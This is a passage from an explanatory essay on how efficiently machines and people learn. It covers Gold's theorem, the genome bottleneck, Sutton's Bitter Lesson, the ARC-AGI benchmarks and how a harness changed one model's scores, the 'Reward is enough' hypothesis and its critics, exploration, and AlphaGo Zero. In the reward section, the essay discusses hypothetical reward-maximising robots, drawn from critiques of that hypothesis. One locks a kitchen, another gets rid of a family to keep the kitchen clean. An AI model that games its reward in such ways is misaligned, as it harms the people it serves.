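Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument. That seems right, because the third premise is about every learner without built-in grammar, and a few small neural networks are a poor sample of those learners. They also noticed that a model trained on conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as one trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia. If children learn differently from these networks, the networks' failures are weak evidence of what children need. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics by linguists who use language models in their research, objects more broadly to treating the limits of present models as permanent.

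### Gold's theorem

Supporters of Chomsky often cite a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, in *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold imagined a learner that hears an endless series of sentences from an unknown language and guesses the grammar after each sentence. The sentences can come in any order and repeat any number of times, but every sentence of the language must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct grammar and never changes its guess again.

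Suppose the only word is "ba". Language 1 contains only the sentence "ba", language 2 adds "ba ba", language 3 adds "ba ba ba", and so on. An infinite language contains all these sentences. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite language in this family. The speaker repeats "ba" until the learner names language 1, which it must eventually do because language 1 might be the right answer. The speaker then says "ba ba" as well until the learner names language 2, and continues this way forever. The speaker eventually says every possible sentence, so the language is the infinite one, but the learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on it.

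The same trick works against any learner that must choose from a class of languages containing all the finite ones and at least one infinite one. The standard classes of formal grammar that linguists study meet this condition. So a child who considered every grammar in such a class possible could not be sure of finding the right one from examples alone.

The proof depends on demanding conditions, however. The learner hears only correct sentences, and the speaker may order them to mislead. The learner must be able to find exactly the right grammar for any language in the class. Gold showed that much larger classes become learnable if the learner also hears sentences labelled as incorrect, and he suggested that children might get corrections that nobody has recognised as such.

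The result also changes if the speaker picks sentences at random. If a language had three sentences, including "ba ba ba", and the speaker used each a third of the time, the chance of never hearing "ba ba ba" in 20 sentences would be $(2/3)^{20}$, about 1 in 3,300. Its absence is therefore strong evidence that the language doesn't contain it. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner with a preference for simple grammars can identify a wide class of grammars from random sentences. Gold's theorem therefore supports the claim that children need some inductive bias, as every learner does, but it doesn't show that the bias has to be about language.

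### Newborns and the genome

Babies provide more direct evidence of what people start with. Transformer mentions that newborns only minutes old would rather look at blobs arranged like a face than at other patterns. In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of either 4 or 12 syllables to newborns a few days old, who looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. These babies had almost no time to learn about faces or numbers by looking. But something present at birth isn't necessarily innate. Newborns also prefer their own mother's voice, which they can only have learned in the womb.

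The genome puts a limit on how detailed such an inheritance can be. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made the calculation in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would need

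$$10^{14} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of it were about the brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, the genome has ample room. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its wiring is nearly the same in every individual.

Zador pointed out that much animal behaviour appears too early for learning to explain it, and proposed that the genome contains general rules for wiring a brain. A rule such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" takes a few bits to state and can specify billions of connections. He called the genome's limited capacity a bottleneck, and argued that it forces evolution to find compact rules that work in many situations, which helps animals learn quickly.

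*AI Learning Efficiency*, an opinion page on Wellesley College's computer science site, uses a similar figure to argue against the idea that people carry a pre-trained language model in their DNA. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 12 gigabytes, many times the size of the genome. The page concludes that people are more likely to inherit an ability to learn than a store of linguistic information. The calculation rules out inheriting anything like a trained network's list of parameters, but the genome could still hold a lot of innate knowledge in a compact form. Its 750 megabytes could store the text of about a thousand books, and Universal Grammar might fit into a few pages.

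### The Bitter Lesson

If people owe their efficiency to what they are born with, engineers could try to build the same things into machines. Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the standard argument against doing so. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and saw a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Later the program stops improving, and a rival overtakes it by using general methods and far more computing power.

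Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than a human-like understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features displaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. The general methods of search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper, so Sutton advised researchers to build in only the means of making discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

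The history is hard to dispute, but critics have questioned the conclusions drawn from it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the networks that won in computer vision owed much to human design, because their builders had arranged them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's essay also mentions that design among the few things still built in. Gary Marcus has made a similar objection about AlphaZero. So the examples support building in fewer, more general things more clearly than they support building in nothing.

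Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation, but more computation doesn't always provide more experience. A chess program can turn computation into experience by playing itself, while a self-driving car can do so only to the extent that its simulator resembles the road. When experience is scarce, a learner that needs a million examples of a rare event will do badly however fast it runs.

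### Evolution as a search

One way to reconcile Sutton with the nativists is to say that babies are born with a great deal, but that the species acquired all of it through a process much like the search Sutton recommends. The newborn's interest in faces, for example, evolved without a designer. Variations arose in an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and those that led to more descendants spread. On this view, comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions leaves out evolution, which was most of the child's training.

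This weakens the sample-efficiency argument against learning machines, but it doesn't give those machines the structure they lack. Engineers cannot rerun half a billion years of animal evolution, so a machine must get its starting point some other way. In 2025, several well-known researchers publicly debated whether pre-training on human text could provide it.

The argument began in September 2025, when Sutton gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that pre-training might give a language model a good prior, a set of reasonable starting beliefs, from which it could learn by experience. Sutton rejected this. He had no objection to priors as such, but he doubted that predicting text produces any. He argued that a prior has to be a belief about something that can turn out true or false, and that a model that predicts what people would say has no goal and gets no feedback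 from the world on whether it was right. He also denied that children learn mainly by imitation.

Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, replied in a post a few days later and in his own interview with Patel in October. He thought that Sutton underestimated how much animals are born with. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it cannot have learned by trial and error. Since nobody can repeat evolution, Karpathy called pre-training a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for reinforcement learning. He conceded that the result is a different kind of mind from an animal's. He also said that pre-training produces both a large store of facts and a general ability to recognise patterns and solve problems. He wanted to keep the general ability, and suspected that the facts sometimes got in its way.

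Patel published his second thoughts in early October. He agreed with Sutton that language models learn inefficiently and don't keep learning while in use. But he saw imitation and reinforcement learning as parts of one process, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after pre-training followed by reinforcement learning. He argued that without pre-training on text, these models would have had no starting point for reinforcement learning.

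Karpathy and Patel have the better evidence on the narrow question, because reinforcement learning works well on pre-trained language models, as one would expect if pre-training gives them useful starting beliefs. But pre-training differs from evolution in how much it can pass on. Zador calculates that evolution passes on at most 750 megabytes, so it has to pass on mostly the means of learning. Pre-training is much less constrained, because it passes on many gigabytes of parameters. It also depends on human data, so a machine that begins this way has learned alone only in the sense that nobody wrote its knowledge in.

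### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a whole definition of intelligence around this issue in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Intelligence, for Chollet, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to its priors, its experience, and how far the new situations differ from familiar ones. His full formula is long, but its core is an average over many tasks of

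$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

with the amounts on the bottom measured in bits of relevant information. Suppose two systems reach full skill, scored as 1, on a task whose difficulty is 60. If one started with 10 bits of priors and used 50 bits of experience, it scores 1. If the other started with the same priors and used 590 bits, it scores 0.1. Nobody can work out the exact value for a real system, because Chollet defined the quantities through Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate in general.

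As a practical substitute, Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns one grid in each pair into the other. The player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To keep priors equal, the puzzles require only what he took to be basic human knowledge, such as object persistence, counting and simple geometry. To limit the value of experience, every puzzle uses a different rule and some puzzles remain secret.

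Ordinary people did quite well. LeGris and colleagues found in *H-ARC* (2024) that online participants solved 64% of the harder public set on average, and that nearly every puzzle was solved by some of them but not all. Language models did very badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with about 170 times the computing power. The model had been trained on most of the public practice puzzles. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

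ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or use rules that depend on context. At least two human testers had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best AI systems at the time scored below 10%. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by playing. ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people were able to solve all the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions they took. The best model at the release scored 0.5%, by ARC Prize's revised figures, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

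### Two scores for one model

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. Engineers call such software a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two of them at six settings of the model's reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
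| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can carry over from one request to the next. Under the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. If it works out that a lever opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these features made a large difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

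The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. The article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

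Which harness gives the truer score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter may be fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking on earlier turns.

The number of actions Astra took is more relevant to sample efficiency than either total. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many per level. Its notes briefly described each game, including where the objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient with their actions even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that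 it was wrong. Astra's result is evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot learn a new task from little experience.

The result has limits, some of which ARC Prize acknowledges. The games are small, their rules never change, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a few dozen kinds of game are a narrow sample of human skills.

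Chollet's formula also counts more than the actions in a game. Astra was pre-trained on a vast amount of text before it played any of the games, and that belongs in the formula's denominator, either as priors or as experience. The BabyLM results suggest that this pre-training matters. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing their small models by giving them a task in the prompt, but concluded that models with so little training cannot reliably learn that way. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the Strict limit. Astra's quick learning thus seems to result from a great deal of earlier, slow learning, much as Karpathy described. People may have got their ability to learn quickly in a similar way, from evolution, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count that earlier stage for either people or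 models.

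## The argument that maximising reward is enough

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, hypothesises that perception, language, social skill and every other ability associated with intelligence, in animals and machines, serve to gain reward for an agent. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. If so, engineers do not need a separate training goal for each ability, because a single reward in a rich enough world could produce them all.

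"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To eat well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Another example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness, as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. To do well, the robot would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things are, listen to conversation for signs of future mess, and persuade small children to make less mess.

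The argument has four premises:

1. A single number, the reward, can express a goal.
2. A rich environment demands many abilities of any agent that is to gain a high reward there.
3. An agent that gains a high reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
4. Learning by trial and error can produce such an agent.

If all four hold, a powerful enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would become an AGI. Silver and colleagues present the fourth as a separate conjecture, so someone could accept their account of what intelligence is for and still doubt that anyone can build it with reinforcement learning.

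"Reward is enough" makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so some knowledge must be innate, and an artificial agent would get such knowledge from its designers. A successful agent may also need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and accepts that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. It also allows people to set the reward, and the environment to include teachers and libraries. The paper therefore doesn't claim that a machine could reach general intelligence without built-in knowledge, human data or human direction.

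### Can one number express a goal?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the first premise. They argue that animals and people pursue several conflicting objectives, and that adding these up into one number loses something.

Suppose a kitchen robot can behave in three ways. Scrubbing all night scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, standing still scores 0 and 10, and gentle cleaning scores 4 on both. The owner can't tolerate filth or noise, so wants gentle cleaning. If the reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of $w$ on cleanliness and $1-w$ on quiet, the three behaviours earn $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. The larger of the first two rewards is at least 5 for any $w$, so no choice of weights makes gentle cleaning the best behaviour.

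Making the reward the lower of the two scores solves this. Gentle cleaning then earns 4, the others earn nothing, and the reward is still a single number. Silver and colleagues mention weighted sums only as an example of what a reward can represent.

Absolute priorities are harder to express. An owner might want the robot to be as safe as possible, and to consider cleanliness only when choosing between equally safe options. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single number can represent such a ranking if both quantities vary continuously. If both are instead scored in whole grades, with cleanliness running from 0 to 99, a reward of 100 × safety + cleanliness always puts safety first, but only when outcomes are certain. A 0.5% chance of losing one grade of safety lowers the expected reward by half a point, so the robot would accept that risk for one extra point of cleanliness.

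David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved a more general limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward, the kind used in most reinforcement learning, depends only on the present situation and what the agent does in it. Abel and colleagues considered three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of sequences of events. In each case they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

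A small example shows why. A robot visits two rooms in turn, and in each it can go left or right. Its task is to go the same way in both rooms, and either direction will do. Let going left and right earn $a$ and $b$ in the first room, and $c$ and $d$ in the second. The acceptable behaviours earn $a+c$ and $b+d$, and the unacceptable ones earn $a+d$ and $b+c$. But

$$(a+c)+(b+d) = (a+d)+(b+c),$$

so the two acceptable behaviours cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are.

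The difficulty disappears if the robot's situation in the second room includes a record of which way it went in the first, because the reward can then depend on whether the directions match. Silver and colleagues define an environment as something that may respond to the agent's whole history, so their rewards need not be Markov. In 2023 Michael Bowling, Abel and others identified the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a set of preferences, and one of those conditions rules out absolute priorities.

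Sutton holds the broader view that all goals amount to maximising one number. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he said that people who want both an expensive car and a nice home seem to have several goals, yet they trade one off against the other. He admitted that reward might have several dimensions, but he likes the simplicity of a single number and will keep it as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can.

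The argument about abilities doesn't require rewards to be able to represent every goal. Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis from that claim, and they need only some goal that a reward can represent and that is hard enough to require intelligence. Abel's proof doesn't rule out satisfying hunger as such a goal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and the basic use of language. They think that subtler uses, such as persuading someone without losing their trust, are likely to need several objectives. But an agent with one long-term reward would also have a reason to protect trust, since people stop cooperating with someone who has tricked them.

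Their point about changing goals is better. If the owner has a baby and quiet becomes more important, a robot that keeps separate scores for cleanliness and quiet can adjust almost at once, while one trained only on the combined reward has to learn again. This gives engineers a good reason to use several rewards, but it doesn't show that a single one could never lead to general intelligence.

### Is the claim true by definition?

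Sutton told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The third premise does look like a definition. If an environment "demands" an ability when no agent can gain a high reward without it, then every agent that gains a high reward has that ability, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The argument would be empty without its second premise. Silver and colleagues claim that many simple rewards would lead to much the same abilities if the world is complex enough. This goes further than their observation that a designer could produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving an agent points for naming objects correctly. They imagine an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people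 to help, invent new ways of quarrying, and eventually found a company.

This could be false, and for some rewards it probably is. The kitchen robot could keep the kitchen spotless by locking the door after the first clean, which takes very little intelligence. The pebble example avoids this problem because there is always another pebble to collect, while there is a limit to how clean a kitchen can be. But an agent could gather many pebbles by shovelling on one beach. It would need to found a company only to get close to the maximum, and trial and error produces agents that are good but not perfect at gaining reward. The argument is therefore weaker than it looks if "high reward" means the maximum in the third premise and only a lot in the fourth.

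Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that the kitchen robot could achieve permanent cleanliness by getting rid of the plates, the pets, the children and their parents. He concludes that a designer must impose constraints from outside, and that these bring human intelligence back into the learning process. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a useful robot, but it barely weakens the claim about abilities, because a robot would need a good deal of perception and planning to get rid of a whole family.

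Glukhov also charges Silver and colleagues with reviving behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments. Its best-known member, B. F. Skinner, extended this explanation to language and culture. Glukhov matches the behaviourists' stimuli to states, their responses to actions, and their reinforcement to reward. He argues that behaviourism declined because nobody could explain complex human behaviour without referring to what goes on inside the mind, and that the reward hypothesis has the same weakness.

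Silver and colleagues had already answered that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but treated them as secondary. Sutton's answer to Hanson is more convincing, though Sutton admitted that he had never studied the controversy closely. He said that researchers in his field study the algorithms inside the agent, including its model of the world. He thinks reward is enough for specifying the problem but "not for the solution". An agent that needs a model to gain reward will have to build one, but the hypothesis doesn't describe how.

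Hanson raised an old difficulty about children learning to speak. A mother corrects "we go to the store" to "we went to the store", and the child goes on saying "go". It is hard to identify what reward eventually teaches the child the past tense. Sutton's general answer to worries about missing rewards is that a learner develops a sense of whether things are going well, as the noughts-and-crosses program did by learning a value for each position. This explains how a distant reward can shape behaviour long before it arrives, but it doesn't identify the distant reward for saying "went".

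Hanson also described experiments from the 1970s in which animals kept pressing a lever for food even with a bowl of free food nearby. Sutton suggested that animals and people value understanding the world for its own sake, and said that "we don't know what our rewards are". He may well be right, but this makes the hypothesis harder to test on living things than on machines, whose designers know what the reward is. If researchers can propose a new reward whenever the known ones fail to explain what an animal does, no behaviour can count against the hypothesis.

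### The exploration problem

An agent can learn from a reward only after it has received one. For example, an agent might get a reward of 1 for opening a lock and nothing otherwise. If the lock opens only after the right series of 20 choices, with 4 options each time, then only one of the $4^{20}$ (about 1.1 trillion) possible series earns the reward.

If the learner chooses at random, its chance of opening the lock in a million attempts is about one in 1.1 million. Until it succeeds once, it has no reward to learn from. If every value starts at zero, passing values back from later positions to earlier ones doesn't help, because they all stay at zero until a reward arrives.

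Computing power helps only up to a point. A robot that tried a real lock once a minute would need about 2 million years on average to open it. A simulator running a million attempts a second would need about 13 days, but adding 10 steps to the lock would raise that to more than 36,000 years. A learner that found out after each choice whether it was right could open the original 20-step lock in at most 80 choices. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way.

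One remedy is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common version is

$$\text{bonus}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the learner has been in situation $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta$ at 1, the first visit to a situation earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Suppose that the lock goes back to the start after a wrong choice, and that a counter shows how many steps the learner has completed. Each new number on the counter earns a large bonus, so the learner keeps returning to the furthest point it has reached and trying something else there. If it remembers what it has tried, it needs at most $4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 840$ choices.

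Without the counter, the curiosity bonus does not help, because the learner cannot tell a promising start from a bad one. Curiosity works where progress looks different from failure. It can also mislead a learner, because many new things are not useful. Some programs measure novelty by how badly they predicted what they would see next. When researchers put a television showing random pictures in a maze, one such program had trouble leaving the television.

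Programs that learn from reward can struggle when rewards are rare, and a bonus for exploring can help. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. In 2015 a DeepMind program that did better than people on many Atari games scored zero on this one. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave a program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it beat the average human score without seeing any human play. The method suits this game because getting further usually means reaching a new room.

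Another remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easy tasks and makes them harder. A teacher could set the lock so that only the last choice remained, let the learner find it in a few tries, and then set the lock two choices from the end. But to do this, the teacher has to know the combination, or at least be able to return to a position from which someone has already opened the lock. If nobody can yet do a task, a teacher can only guess which easier tasks will prepare the learner for it.

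Human data can also shorten the search. A learner that has watched enough people open similar locks might pick the right option 90% of the time at each step. Its chance of getting all 20 right would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so it would soon have successes to learn from. Pre-training gives language models this kind of head start, which a system that starts from nothing lacks.

Silver and colleagues' partial answer is that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself. It can predict what it will observe, learn which situations tend to come before reward, and watch other agents. These methods help, but an agent must receive at least one reward before it can learn to predict reward, and watching others helps only if they already know what to do.

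Rewards are easier to find in the natural world than in the lock example. A squirrel will find some nuts by luck, and a few more as its searching improves. But the second premise relies on tasks that demand a wide range of abilities, and luck is often least likely to help with these. For example, a pebble company may produce nothing until its founder has made a long series of good decisions, even though the first pebbles on the beach are easy to find. The environment determines whether a series of small rewards leads all the way from simple skills to general intelligence, and nobody has shown that such a series does so for a machine.

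### Evolution as an existence proof

Supporters of learning from experience often answer that evolution has already produced intelligence this way. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, writing for the venture capital firm EQT Ventures, explain why Silver's approach appeals to them. They write that evolution had no earlier intelligence to imitate and that its only feedback was survival.

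This is good evidence that general intelligence can arise without a designer or examples. If the brain is a physical system that a computer could imitate, it is also evidence that a machine could become generally intelligent through a similar process. Glukhov objects that evolution has no goal and does not maximise reproduction. For example, primates mostly have one baby at a time, although their ancestors had litters. He is right that evolution is not an agent pursuing a reward, but it still produced general intelligence. If anything, an undirected process is stronger evidence of what is possible without a designer.

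Another of his points is more damaging to the second premise. Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth, with bacteria a distant second, and neither has a brain, so organisms can thrive without the intelligence that the natural world supposedly demands. Silver and colleagues can reply that different environments and bodies call for different abilities. In that case, a machine might need a particular combination of body, rivals and surroundings to become intelligent, and a rich world with a simple reward would not be enough.

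We also can't infer from evolution's success how likely that success was. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how likely it was would live on a planet where it had arisen. Some of the evidence avoids this bias. Crows and octopuses became good at solving problems separately from our own ancestors, so at least some parts of intelligence must have evolved more than once, though only one surviving species has developed language and science.

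The amount of computation required is even less certain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all animals had performed about $10^{41}$ operations over the course of evolution. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, which is 200 trillion times less. Cotra's figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in. But evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, so engineers who aim for it may need far less. Nobody knows how much less, and the fact that evolution produced intelligence over more than half a billion years doesn't show that an engineering project would ever finish.

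Evolution also worked on two levels. As Vamplew and colleagues emphasise, it favoured a single outcome, reproduction, but it produced animals with many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst, pain and attachment to others. For salt alone, the body has taste receptors, signals from eating and a check on the concentration of the blood. These drives solve the exploration problem by giving an animal frequent feedback on matters that affect its descendants only much later. Anyone building a machine must either design such drives by hand or search for them, and the search is the part of evolution that used the most resources.

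### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in April 2025 with *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that high-quality human data would soon run short in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people could not take a system far beyond what people already know. As The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* summarises their forecast, experience will become the main way in which AI improves, and there will eventually be far more of it than there is human data. Their new kind of agent has four features:

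- It learns from one long stream of experience. A health assistant might follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adapt its advice, whereas a chatbot usually answers each request and starts afresh.
- It acts and observes through many channels, including computer programs, sensors and laboratory equipment, as well as conversation.
- Its rewards come from what happens in the world. A person who reads a cake recipe and rates it is guessing, but a person who eats the cake and reports on the taste is providing real feedback.
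- It plans and reasons from its own experience, using a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, and is free to think in ways that people do not.

To support the fourth feature, they point out that a system trained to imitate human reasoning from a few centuries ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's physics, and could have gone beyond it only by making predictions and checking them against the world.

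The paper is more practical than *Reward is enough*, and its treatment of goals is somewhat closer to the critics' position. Silver and Sutton replace a simple, fixed reward with one that can change in response to the user. A user might ask to get fitter, and the system would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then change the combination if the user was unhappy with the results. Keeping a person involved deals with Vamplew's point about changing goals and part of Glukhov's about the kitchen robot. It helps less with exploration. A health assistant gets feedback every day, but a scientist working on a new material may wait years to find out whether an idea works.

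Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a more radical plan. Huang and Lin call the proposed system a "superlearner" and say it will learn in "a world built to teach it". It would learn without pre-training or imitation, so it would lack the advantage of the learner that already gets each step of the lock 90% right. The world would have to make up for that by providing a path of achievable rewards, much as a curriculum does. Designing that world may take most of the effort, and people would do it, at least at first.

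The company has the means to try. Investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026, and in June it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September Kahn reported that six "cofounders" had joined, four of them from DeepMind. Three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the level of the best human players at the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019. Unlike the planned superlearner, AlphaStar began by imitating human games.

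One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning at the company. In 2025 he, Silver and others published a study in *Nature* that bears on the "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They had a computer search for a learning rule for agents, judging each candidate by how much reward agents gained using it. The rule it found beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and also did well on games not used in the search. So learning can supply part of the learning method, though people chose the games and the measure of success.

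That study came from DeepMind. Ineffable Intelligence appears to have published no results by early October 2026, and it confirmed the new appointments to Kahn but declined to say more.

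## Learning by self-play in games

Much of the confidence in Silver's approach comes from board games, where programs he helped build learned by self-play, as the noughts-and-crosses program did. Go was the hardest of the classic board games for computers. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. No computer can search every possible continuation, and nobody had found good rules for telling who is ahead.

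AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player, learned partly from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its policy network, which selects moves, and its value network, which evaluates positions. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

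AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that they did without them because human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or missing for some problems.

### The AlphaGo Zero algorithm

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with one and trained it in a loop:

1. The network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is $p$, a probability for each possible move. The other is $v$, a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.
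2. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. Each time it follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet considered, asks the network for a forecast, and adds that forecast to the running average of every move on the path.
3. The program plays one of the moves it tried most often, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules give the result, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
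4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its outputs move closer to the findings of the search and the result of the game.

In the second step, the program always follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(a) + k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average forecast after that move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $N$ is the number of tries for all moves together, and $k$ is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as the program tries them. After many tries the choice depends mainly on how well each move has turned out.

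The training step reduces this quantity, called the loss:

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match $\pi$, the share of tries that the search gave to each move. The third is a small penalty on large parameters, $\theta$, which makes the network less likely to memorise its games. Suppose the search tried move A 1,200 times and move B 400 times, so $\pi$ is 0.75 and 0.25, but the network gave each move a probability of 0.5. The second term is then 0.69, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched $\pi$. If the network's forecast was 0.2 and the player won, the first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and training pushes the forecast up.

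The program can improve by training on data it produces itself because the search and the rules add information that the network lacks. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, where the rules give the true result, so even with a random network the search finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then teaches the network to evaluate late positions without playing them out. Searches from slightly earlier positions can use those evaluations, and accurate values spread back towards the opening, as they did in the noughts-and-crosses table. Because this process doesn't use human games, human skill doesn't limit how well the program can learn to play.

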